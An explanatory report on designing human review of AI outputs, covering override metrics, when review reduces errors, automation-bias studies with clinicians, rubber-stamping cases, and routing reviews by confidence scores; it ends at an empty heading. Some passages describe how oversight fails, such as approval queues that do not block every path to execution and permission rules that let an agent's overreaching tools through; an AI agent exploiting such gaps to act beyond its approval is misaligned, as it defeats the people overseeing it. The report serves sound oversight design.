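# Designing human review of AI outputs and measuring whether reviewers disagree

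## What a human review point is for and how its value is counted

In human review of AI outputs, a person examines what an AI system recommends, or is about to do, before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist confirms or rejects a bleed that software has marked on a head scan. A caseworker signs off a benefit award, a judge reads a risk score before deciding on bail, and a programmer approves a command that a coding agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step software tasks) has queued. A *review point* is the step at which the person can approve, change, reject or escalate the AI output. The *recommendation* is the output under review, whether a score, a draft, a decision or a proposed action.

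The usual reason for adding a human review point is to prevent harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. But they warn that reviewers can introduce errors and biases of their own, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) cautions in a paper on automated decisions that adding a person does not by itself produce better outcomes.

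### Ways to disagree

A reviewer who doubts a recommendation can reject it, edit it, pass it to someone with more authority or expertise, or hold it until more information arrives. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which deals with software that reads invoices and bank statements, has the organisation set the permitted actions in advance: confirm, correct, abstain or escalate. An *override* is narrower than disagreement because it requires a final decision by the reviewer that differs in substance from the recommendation. Correcting a typo in a refusal letter therefore does not count, and an escalated case counts only if the final decision differs from the recommendation.

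The options given to a reviewer matter because someone who can only approve or reject must record a partial doubt as one or the other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a platform for building AI agents: a plain confirmation and a "return of control", which lets the person change an action's parameters or add context before it runs.

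For agents, designers also need to check how the pause works. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. Software can behave differently from the workflow diagram, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends following a proposed action from start to finish to see whether rejection blocks every path to execution and whether a modified action needs fresh approval. Its author's personal approval queue failed this audit.

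### The four outcomes

In this invented example, an AI system at a benefits office recommends whether to grant or refuse each claim. It makes 1,000 recommendations a week, of which 50 are wrong. One reviewer examines them all and overturns 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 10 of the 950 right ones. The example assumes that the office has *ground truth*, which real offices seldom have. Ground truth is the correct answer to every claim, established independently of both the AI and the reviewer.

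| | Reviewer overturns it | Reviewer lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation wrong | 40 (error caught) | 10 (error missed) | 50 |
| Recommendation right | 10 (error introduced) | 940 (correctly passed) | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The office began with 50 errors and ends with 20, ten that the reviewer missed and ten that the reviewer created.

The *detection rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The *false override rate* is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides, here 10 of 950, or about 1.1%. The *override rate* is the share of all recommendations that the reviewer overrides, here 5%. Two reviewers with the same override rate can have very different detection and false override rates. *Override precision* is the share of overrides in which the recommendation was wrong, here 40 of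 50. It equals the detection rate in this example only because the number of overrides happens to equal the number of wrong recommendations.

Researchers who study human-AI decisions call accepting incorrect advice *over-reliance* and rejecting correct advice *under-reliance* (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026).

Reviewers can miss errors through automation bias or rubber-stamping. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. It contributes to the ten missed errors, but that count does not measure it, because some of the files may have contained no evidence that the recommendation was wrong. A careful caseworker without any AI would have decided those files wrongly too. *Rubber-stamping* is approving a recommendation without an examination that could have led to a different decision. Someone who approved all 1,000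 recommendations unread would have a detection rate of zero and a false override rate of zero, but 950 of the decisions would still be correct, so a high share of correct outcomes is poor evidence of review.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, proposes an indicator: an operator who never overrides a machine with a known, non-zero error rate is not reviewing. This holds over a long run of cases but can be unfair over a short one, since at a 5% error rate a random batch of twenty recommendations contains no errors about a third of the time.

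Because there are two ways to go wrong, one rate alone is easy to game. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people work with AI, observes that scoring only the errors caught rewards suspicion. Its remedy is signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm; Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same theory to oversight. The measure of discrimination is

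d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate),

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A reviewer who overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often scores zero, however many errors they catch. The benefits reviewer scores about 3.1, which is very good.

### When review reduces errors

The rule for net errors follows from the table. Let N be the number of recommendations, p the share that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false override rate. Without review there are Np errors. With review, the errors that remain are

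Np(1 − d) + N(1 − p)f,

the missed ones plus the introduced ones. Subtracting, review removes Npd errors and adds N(1 − p)f. It reduces errors only when the errors caught exceed the errors introduced, that is, when pd > (1 − p)f. Override precision above one half is the same condition in other words.

Human reviewers can make results worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 online participants assess used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. The advice they overrode was wrong in 9.7% of all trials and right in 20.8%, so their interventions raised the error rate from 25% to about 36%. Their pooled detection rate was 39% and their false override rate 28%, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.3. The participants were not trained caseworkers, and a used-car price is hard to judge from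 a listing, but people in much the same position do a good deal of checking.

Under this rule, a reviewer who reduces total errors can start to increase them when the AI improves. Suppose the benefits office installs a better model that makes 10 errors a week instead of 50, and the reviewer's two rates stay the same. The reviewer now catches 8 errors and introduces about 10, leaving the office with about 12 where the AI alone would have left 10. This happens because the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and slightly more right answers to spoil. With these rates, review breaks even at an AI error rate of about 1.3%. Only measurement can show whether a reviewer's rates do stay the same when errors become rare.

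Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) state in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that sending a set of cases to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer is more accurate on those cases than the model is. In the benefits office, that means comparing the reviewer's 98% with the AI's 95%. They tested a model that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. For the days sent to review, they calculated that a reviewer would have to be more than 93.05% accurate to help. When they varied the reviewer's assumed accuracy, review began to help somewhere between 90% and 95%. If the office sends only its hardest claims to the reviewer, it has to compare the reviewer and the AI on those claims rather than use the AI's overall 95%.

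The table also assumes that every justified override produces a correct decision. That is true of yes-or-no decisions, but a reviewer who rightly rejects an award of £410 may replace it with another wrong figure. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error checks in the US food-benefit programme. In the simulation, reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the AI flags, and failed corrections still take up their time. If the same proportion held in the benefits office, 32 of the 40 catches would end in a correct award, leaving 28 errors instead of 20.

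Offices rarely have a full count of their errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that undetected errors grow with the number of outputs, while the institution observes only the errors that someone detected. If a benefits caseload doubles at constant rates, the weekly catch rises from 40 to 80, which makes the review team look worthwhile. The missed errors also double, from 10 to 20, but they don't appear in the review log.

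Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to identify fraud, and for a time it charged people without any human involvement. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, report that a later audit found 93% of those automated findings to be wrong, compared with 44% of findings where a human reviewer took part. The gap suggests that the reviewers helped, although they still approved many false accusations and the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. The figures are also only partial evidence of the reviewers' value, because they cover only people accused of fraud and leave out any genuine fraud that reviewers let go.

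### Adding the costs

Some errors do more harm than others, and review takes time. Suppose the 40 errors caught were small overpayments, while the 10 introduced were refusals to families entitled to support. If a wrongful refusal does five times the harm of an overpayment, the reviewer has prevented 40 units of harm and caused 50, even though the number of errors fell by 30. In an illustrative river scenario, Yu and colleagues assign a loss of 100 units to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. If the reviewer is perfect, reviewing a "safe" prediction is worthwhile once its chance of being wrong passes 1%, while reviewing a "too warm" prediction is worthwhile only once that chance passes 33%.

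Where all errors cost about the same, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives a compact condition. Let q be the probability that the output is correct, r the probability of an error remaining after review, c the cost of a review and L the loss from an error. Accepting the output unreviewed has an expected loss of (1 − q)L; reviewing it costs c + rL. Review is cheaper when

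q < 1 − r − c/L.

For the benefits office, q is 0.95 and r is 0.02, so review is worthwhile only if c/L is below 0.03. If a review takes six minutes, an error must take more than 200 minutes to put right, in staff time or its equivalent. The totals give the same threshold, since 100 hours of reviewing removes 30 errors, or one error per 200 minutes.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this kind of threshold a break-even defect cost and prefers reporting it to choosing the cost of an error for the reader. That seems right for benefits decisions, where a manager and a refused claimant would assign very different costs to the same mistake.

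### Four conditions for effective oversight

The counts can show that a review point is failing without showing why. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that a person overseeing an AI system must meet, and the designer of a review point can work on each one.

*Causal power* means the reviewer can change what happens. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work, or an office that ignores the reviewer's input by default. Placing the review before an action becomes irreversible helps meet this condition, as does giving the reviewer authority to refuse.

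*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the case to recognise a risk and which action would avert it. Much of review design aims to improve this access by selecting which outputs deserve attention, supplying the evidence behind a recommendation, training reviewers, and having them form a view before they see the AI's answer.

A reviewer also needs *self-control*, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Reviewers lose it when they are exhausted or when the work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Workload, breaks and job design affect it most directly.

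A reviewer has *fitting intentions* if they want to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight. An employer influences these intentions by how it treats reviewers who disagree. Sterz and colleagues note that a duty to explain decisions may make reviewers more attentive, but that reviewers who must file a report after every override may stop overriding.

Override records, planted errors (recommendations known to be wrong, placed in the queue as a test) and blind second judgements mainly help an organisation find out whether the conditions hold. That check is needed because the account is conceptual. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that it lacks empirical validation, and Sterz and colleagues write that linking specific design features to conditions will take considerable research. A reviewer could plausibly meet all four conditions to a fair degree and still introduce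 more errors than they catch. The conditions are most useful for diagnosing the problem once the detection rate has turned out to be poor.

### What error counts leave out

Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles for a human in the loop, one of which is correcting errors. Others include giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects, and making someone answerable for it. In the benefits office, the 940 recommendations that the reviewer rightly lets pass add nothing to the error count. But some of them are refusals, and a refused claimant may want a person to explain the decision and listen to an objection. The law may also require a person's involvement regardless of the error count.

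Crootof and colleagues discuss two claims about how human involvement serves dignity. The stronger claim is that a human presence in itself makes a decision more humane. They find it easier to accept the weaker claim, that the reviewer must do something for the claimant, such as weigh their circumstances or let them contest the result. Unlike the stronger claim, the weaker one sets a requirement that an organisation can check, and a reviewer who rubber-stamps outputs does not meet it.

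Accountability depends on what the reviewer is actually able to know and do. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An organisation that withholds these from a reviewer and still blames them creates what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame and the system and its designers escape it. Crootof and colleagues advise policymakers to decide what role they want a person to fill before adding one. If the benefits office wants refused claimants to get a hearing, it will have to check whether they got one, because an 80% detection rate doesn't show that.

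## How often reviewers approve wrong recommendations, and why

The reviewer in the benefits example catches 80% of the AI's errors. Doctors and nurses in experiments have mostly done worse.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they took to be an AI system. They gave each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

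When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct on 19.8% of mammograms, moderately experienced radiologists on 24.8% and very experienced radiologists on 45.5%.

Those figures compare images that had correct suggestions with images that had wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but its figures are a poor estimate of how often this happens at work.

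### Trials from 2025 and 2026

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions or ignore them. Half the physicians had access to the original suggestions. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

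Reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group given sound suggestions and 73.3% in the group given some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the sound group and 76.1% in the flawed group. Only three of the flawed group's six cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice the average. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, physicians still got the first diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with bad advice. The radiologists did much worse, although the tasks have little in common. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show how much the course helped.

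Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones (112 of 680). The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Without those, participants accepted 51.7% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13.1% of the correct ones.

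Review helped by the rule for net errors, cutting them from 748 to 486, but only because the AI was wrong so often. With the same detection and false override rates, review would add more errors than it removed if the AI were wrong less than about a quarter of the time.

Participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and they won or lost points accordingly. Of the 68 participants, 28 accepted the AI's first wrong recommendation, and an average of 34 accepted each of the eleven wrong recommendations. Seeing the AI make repeated mistakes did not obviously make people more careful, though the later cases may have been harder to judge.

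Before any feedback, the reviewers trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones on a seven-point scale. But reviewers who doubt a recommendation, or who read the case correctly themselves, do not always override it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee doctors who had put a breast image in the right BI-RADS category still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate 19.4% of the time.

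Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. In two experiments, 223 physicians treated a series of 60 fictitious patients for a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients "highly sensitive" to the treatment and half "lowly sensitive", but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. Physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others, so they withheld the drug from many patients it would have helped. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others.

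The contrary evidence was weaker than it sounds because it depended on which patients the physicians chose to treat. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to establish how such patients fare without the drug. Reviewers who follow a recommendation rarely see what would have happened otherwise. Still, the full set of 60 patients gave each physician a fair comparison, with roughly 35 treated and 25 untreated. The correct score for the drug's effectiveness was zero out of 100, but physicians gave it 68 for one group and 47 for the other. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the label may have been reasonable, because the disease was fictitious and physicians had no knowledge of their own to check the label against.

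### Reviewers who rarely follow the AI

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* that dermatologists usually kept a correct judgment when AI advice contradicted it. The 223 dermatologists each judged 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice, which was wrong for five of the images. In 569 instances, a dermatologist who had been right at first received wrong advice. The dermatologist abandoned the right answer in only 82 of those instances (14.4%).

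In another 546 cases, the dermatologist was already wrong before seeing the wrong advice, and corrected the answer in only three. In total, 625 of the 1,115 cases with wrong advice ended in a wrong answer. Of those 625 answers, 543 were wrong before the advice arrived, and only 82 came from changing a correct answer after seeing it. When both kinds of error are counted, the dermatologists' error rate is 56%, which looks no better than the nurses'.

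| | Reviewers | Share of AI output that was wrong | Right decision when the AI was wrong | Right decision when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 | 20% to 46%, by experience | 80% to 82% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses, 9 physicians | 11 of 21 | 50% | 84% |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | 5 of 24 | 44% | 70% |

Only the dermatologists recorded an answer before seeing the advice, so only in their figures can we separate deference from errors they would have made anyway. Recording that answer may also have made them stick to it. Küper and colleagues counted undecided answers (those near the middle of the scale) as incorrect, which makes the dermatologists' accuracy look somewhat worse.

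The dermatologists made far more errors by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. In 1,384 instances their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and they switched to the right answer in 139 (10%). Their overall accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%, while the AI was right on 79% of the images. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports a similar pattern among endoscopists examining patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer of the gullet. They disregarded correct suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, and correct suggestions led them from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 8%.

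Results from other tests vary just as much. When an AI gave wrong advice on skin lesions, only 10% of the 50 family doctors in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021) correctly disagreed with its diagnosis. In a study from Milan that AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reported in 2026, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases. These results differ too widely for an office to assume that a published detection rate applies to its own reviewers.

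People can still do better with AI than alone even if they approve most of its mistakes, as long as the AI is usually right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found 87 studies that compared people working with AI against people working alone, and 76 reported positive outcomes.

### Bad advice from any source

The Qazi trial may show the effect of bad information in general rather than a particular tendency to trust machines, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The comparison group received correct suggestions, so the 14-point gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

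Comparing reviewers' decisions with and without advice can show whether wrong advice causes errors they would not have made alone. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme interpret 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. The study was small, and the order of the sessions may explain part of the drop because every reader worked unaided first. The dermatologists' accuracy also fell where the advice was wrong, but by less, from 51% before they saw the advice to 44% afterwards.

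In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. According to Sánchez, the advice damaged their diagnoses to a similar extent under both labels.

The objection that reviewers would have believed a colleague just as readily seems largely right about the cause, though there is fairly little evidence for it. It affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the problem. These reviewers still approve wrong recommendations, but a course on the weaknesses of AI is less likely to change that.

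### Offices where almost nothing changes

Experimenters know which recommendations are wrong because they planted the errors. Working offices often know only how seldom their reviewers change anything.

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles after a computer-based interview. The profile determined what help a person could get, and the clerk could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in 2015 that clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases.

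The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the claims because the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and the doctors signed off on the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the software was simple code-matching rather than AI and that the reviews took place after patients had been treated.

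The Polish figure alone does not prove rubber-stamping. If the program was wrong in 0.58% of cases, perfect clerks would have produced that override rate. If it was wrong in 5% of cases, the clerks caught at most 12% of its errors. Telling which is closer to the truth requires knowing the correct profiles, but the "right" profile for an unemployed person is a matter of judgement. A clerk who foresaw a bad result could also have changed an answer during the interview, which would not count as an override. Sánchez lists other explanations for a near-zero override rate, including easy cases and a workflow that gives people no opportunity to disagree.

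The time doctors spent is stronger evidence. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. If the doctors had spent two minutes on some of the claims and no time on the rest, they could have examined only one claim in a hundred. Nearly all of those approvals fit the definition of rubber-stamping, regardless of how good the software's flags were. However, the published count covers only denials, so it can't be used to calculate an override rate.

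### Errors are rare

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a rough imitation of baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

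Experts also miss more problems when problems are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported in 2013 that radiologists missed about 30% of a set of cancers when the researchers mixed the images into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 12% in a test session where half of the images showed cancer.

A reviewer of AI output is also searching for something rare, a wrong recommendation. If the AI errs once in a hundred cases, the reviewer is in a similar position to the volunteers who missed 30%. Applying this result to benefit files is an inference, but the mechanism does not seem specific to images. Filtering out the safest cases may not help much. Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have cancer, so removing half of the cases would at best raise the share among the rest to 0.8%.

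Research on visual search has found that when targets become rare, searchers give up sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find. Wanting stronger evidence can be sensible, as the benefits office shows. When its AI improved from 50 errors a week to 10 and the reviewer's rates stayed the same, the office ended up with about 12 errors a week, more than the AI made alone. Suppose instead that the reviewer becomes more reluctant to override but tells right from wrong as well as before, with d′ still at 3.1. If the detection rate drops from 80% to 60%, the false override rate drops from 1.1% to about 0.2%. The reviewer then misses four errors and introduces about two, for a total of about six.

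That reluctance to override is harmful when a missed error does far more harm than a needless override, as with cancer. Ending the review sooner is worse, because reviewers who look at less of the evidence become less able to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

The rarity of errors also affects how well the experiments' results apply to ordinary work. Between 21% and 52% of the advice shown to the radiologists, nurses and dermatologists was wrong. Reviewers who see an error once a week may well catch a smaller share. But they may also be more careful than the participants, because their decisions affect real patients or claimants.

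### Checking takes effort and approving does not

A reviewer can approve a recommendation with one click, but to override it they have to read the file, find the fault, work out a better answer and usually justify it, sometimes under a production target or the risk of personal liability.

At the benefits office, a proper review takes six minutes and 5% of recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who detects 80% of the errors spends 150 minutes for each one caught. If the AI improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, that rises to 12.5 hours. Approving everything unread takes almost no time and gives the right result in 99% of cases, and the reviewer seldom hears about the other 1%. Even a conscientious person could drift into skimming under these conditions.

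The effort of checking depends on what the AI produces. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can easily check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, but that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. This might explain a puzzling result in a trial that the review describes, where GPT-4 alone scored 92% on complex cases, physicians with access to it scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%. Physicians who can't readily tell a good answer from a bad one may gain little from a model that is better than they are. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, and the trial did not test it.

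The British mammogram readers provide a more direct clue. When the AI raised a false alarm, it put a mark on the image that a reader could inspect at once. On those images, the readers' specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly passed) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. When the AI missed a cancer, there was no mark, and the reader had to search the whole image unaided. On those images, sensitivity fell by 32 points. The readers' eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second than they had without AI (0.44 against 0.47).

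Effort may be only part of the explanation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy case in which the AI tool's marks had suspicion scores of only 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged that case without AI, and two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured the readers. Marks also take time to check, and median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

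If effort is part of the cause, flagging doubtful recommendations should help reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which was deliberately wrong in three. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, derived from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings showed physicians where to spend their effort but also gave them a second opinion on the answer, and the trial can't separate these two effects.

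## Choosing which outputs and actions a person should review

So far, the benefits office example has had one reviewer who spends six minutes on each of 1,000 weekly recommendations, or 100 hours a week. A more realistic office has five reviewers with 25 hours each, which gives them 7,500 minutes in total, or 7.5 minutes per recommendation. If a real check takes 20 minutes because the reviewer has to read the claimant's documents and recalculate the award, they can check 375 recommendations a week. The other 625 will take effect without a real check, even if someone signs them all.

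If the office doesn't choose which 375 to review, its reviewers may well try to check everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI system that had marked student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups later called this inefficient.

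On reflection, participants preferred to check only some of the answers. They suggested checking unusual answers, those with zero or full marks, and those from students whom the AI had narrowly failed. One wanted to start where the AI was least confident. Others picked the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

When the groups sketched their ideal screens, all four added ways to sort or group the answers. Two left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and kept only a button to finish the task. Faas and colleagues suggest a "change grading" button without an "accept" button, to discourage people from regrading everything. But an answer someone examined and left alone then looks the same in the log as an answer nobody opened.

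The workshops are evidence of reviewers' habits but don't show which strategy finds the most errors. But the choice of cases limits the kinds of error a reviewer can find. One participant checked tests with full marks, where the only possible correction was to take points away, and felt bad about it. Likewise, a benefits reviewer who checks only awards will never find a wrongful refusal.

### Before, afterwards or on a trigger

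The office can hold recommendations until a person approves them, let them take effect and check a sample later, or send one to a person only when something triggers a review.

Prior approval is the only one of these review methods that can prevent the harm in every case, provided the reviewer spots the error, but it also delays every correct recommendation. That delay is reasonable for a refusal that could make a family lose its home, but not for a small travel payment.

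Prior approval also makes sense where people have information the AI lacks. A caseworker who has met the claimant may know that the partner named in the file moved out months ago. The AI's confidence could be very high in that case because the missing fact was never in its input.

Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards suits errors that are small and easy to correct. It doesn't help claimants outside the sample, but the office can use a random sample to estimate how often the AI is wrong, and the errors in it may show what to fix. Some decisions are harder to reverse than they look. An office can correct an overpayment in its records in minutes, but the claimant may already have spent the money.

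Escalation sends reviewers only the cases that set off a trigger, which concentrates their time on fewer cases. The trigger can be a fixed rule, such as "all refusals where there are children in the household", or a sign that the system is uncertain. However, a wrong recommendation that sets off no trigger gets no review.

These methods work well together. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. It blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically, and sends the rest to a person. The benefits office could bar the AI from stopping a claimant's existing payments, let it pay unchanged renewals automatically and have a person review a sample later, and hold refusals for approval.

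### Dividing 375 checks

Suppose the office ranks its 1,000 recommendations by risk, and the riskiest 325 contain 35 of the week's 50 errors. The next 50 contain two more errors. Reviewers still catch 80% of the errors in the recommendations they examine.

| How the office uses its 375 checks | Errors examined | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 19 | 15 |
| The 375 riskiest cases | 37 | 30 |
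| The 325 riskiest, plus 50 at random from the rest | 36 | 29 |

Choosing by risk nearly doubles the catch. Giving up 50 of those checks for a random sample costs about one caught error a week.

The office could also have reviewers spend 7.5 minutes on each of the 1,000 cases. They would then see all 50 errors, but they would also see 950 correct recommendations that they could wrongly override, compared with about 340 under the split. If the false override rate stays at 1.1%, reviewers would have to catch about 71% of the errors to do as well overall as they would under the split. That may be achievable if most errors are obvious, such as a missing signature, but it seems unlikely if finding them takes a fresh calculation.

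The advantage of the split depends on how well the ranking predicts errors. If the ranking were no better than chance, the 325 "riskiest" cases would contain about 16 errors, the same as a random draw.

### How routing by confidence works

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, and an office can use that score to rank outputs for review. The office picks a threshold, such as 0.90, and sends recommendations that score below it to a reviewer. The rest take effect without review. To choose the threshold, the office takes past cases whose correct answers it knows and counts how many cases would go to review, and how many errors would get through, at each possible threshold.

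The scores can be useful without being accurate probabilities, as long as wrong recommendations score lower than right ones. The office can then move the threshold until the workload fits. The method fails when a wrong recommendation scores very high, such as 0.99, because a threshold high enough to catch it would send reviewers more cases than they can handle. This can happen when the AI learned from past decisions that contained the same mistake, or when a new kind of case closely resembles an old one.

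Yorke (2026) tested such a rule in *Beyond accuracy*, a paper on assurance in public services. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions put to the British Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, and the rule flagged every label with a score below 0.99 for human review. Yorke compared GPT-4o's labels with those of human coders.

With the standard prompt, the rule flagged 36.0% of the labels. The model was right on 69.6% of all questions and on 83.6% of those the rule did not flag, so the score was informative. But these figures imply that about a third of the wrong labels passed without review.

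Yorke then applied the same rule to other versions of the prompt. Overall accuracy across the eight versions ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but the share of labels flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. In the benefits office, that would mean anywhere from nine to 410 flagged cases a week. The rule flagged the smallest share when the prompt told the model to reason before answering. Under that prompt, the labels it did not flag were right 68.7% of the time, almost the same as the 68.5% for all labels.

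Part of this result comes from how the score was read. The procedure took it from one position in the model's output, which could fall before the final answer when reasoning came first. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. Current models would get more of the labels right than GPT-4o did. But an office could make the same technical mistake with any model, and reviewers who received nine cases a week would have no obvious way to notice it. Yorke argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, as well as on their competence.

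An office might instead run the AI several times and review the cases where the answers differ. In Yorke's experiment, which gave one model eight different prompts, this would have flagged 24.3% of the questions. The model gave the same label under all eight prompts for the other 908 questions, but 191 of those labels differed from the human coders'. Some of these differences may be the coders' mistakes, since a question can cover several topics. Still, running one model with eight prompts is a weak substitute for getting eight independent opinions.

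*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a smaller test in software. A language model labeled software tools by what they could do, so that a user's rule such as "never delete anything" would block the right ones. In a simulation, the rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have stopped. Sending low-confidence labels to a person cut that to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Most of the mistakes had high confidence scores, and only three of the 120 tools scored low enough to trigger a review.

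### What the random share finds

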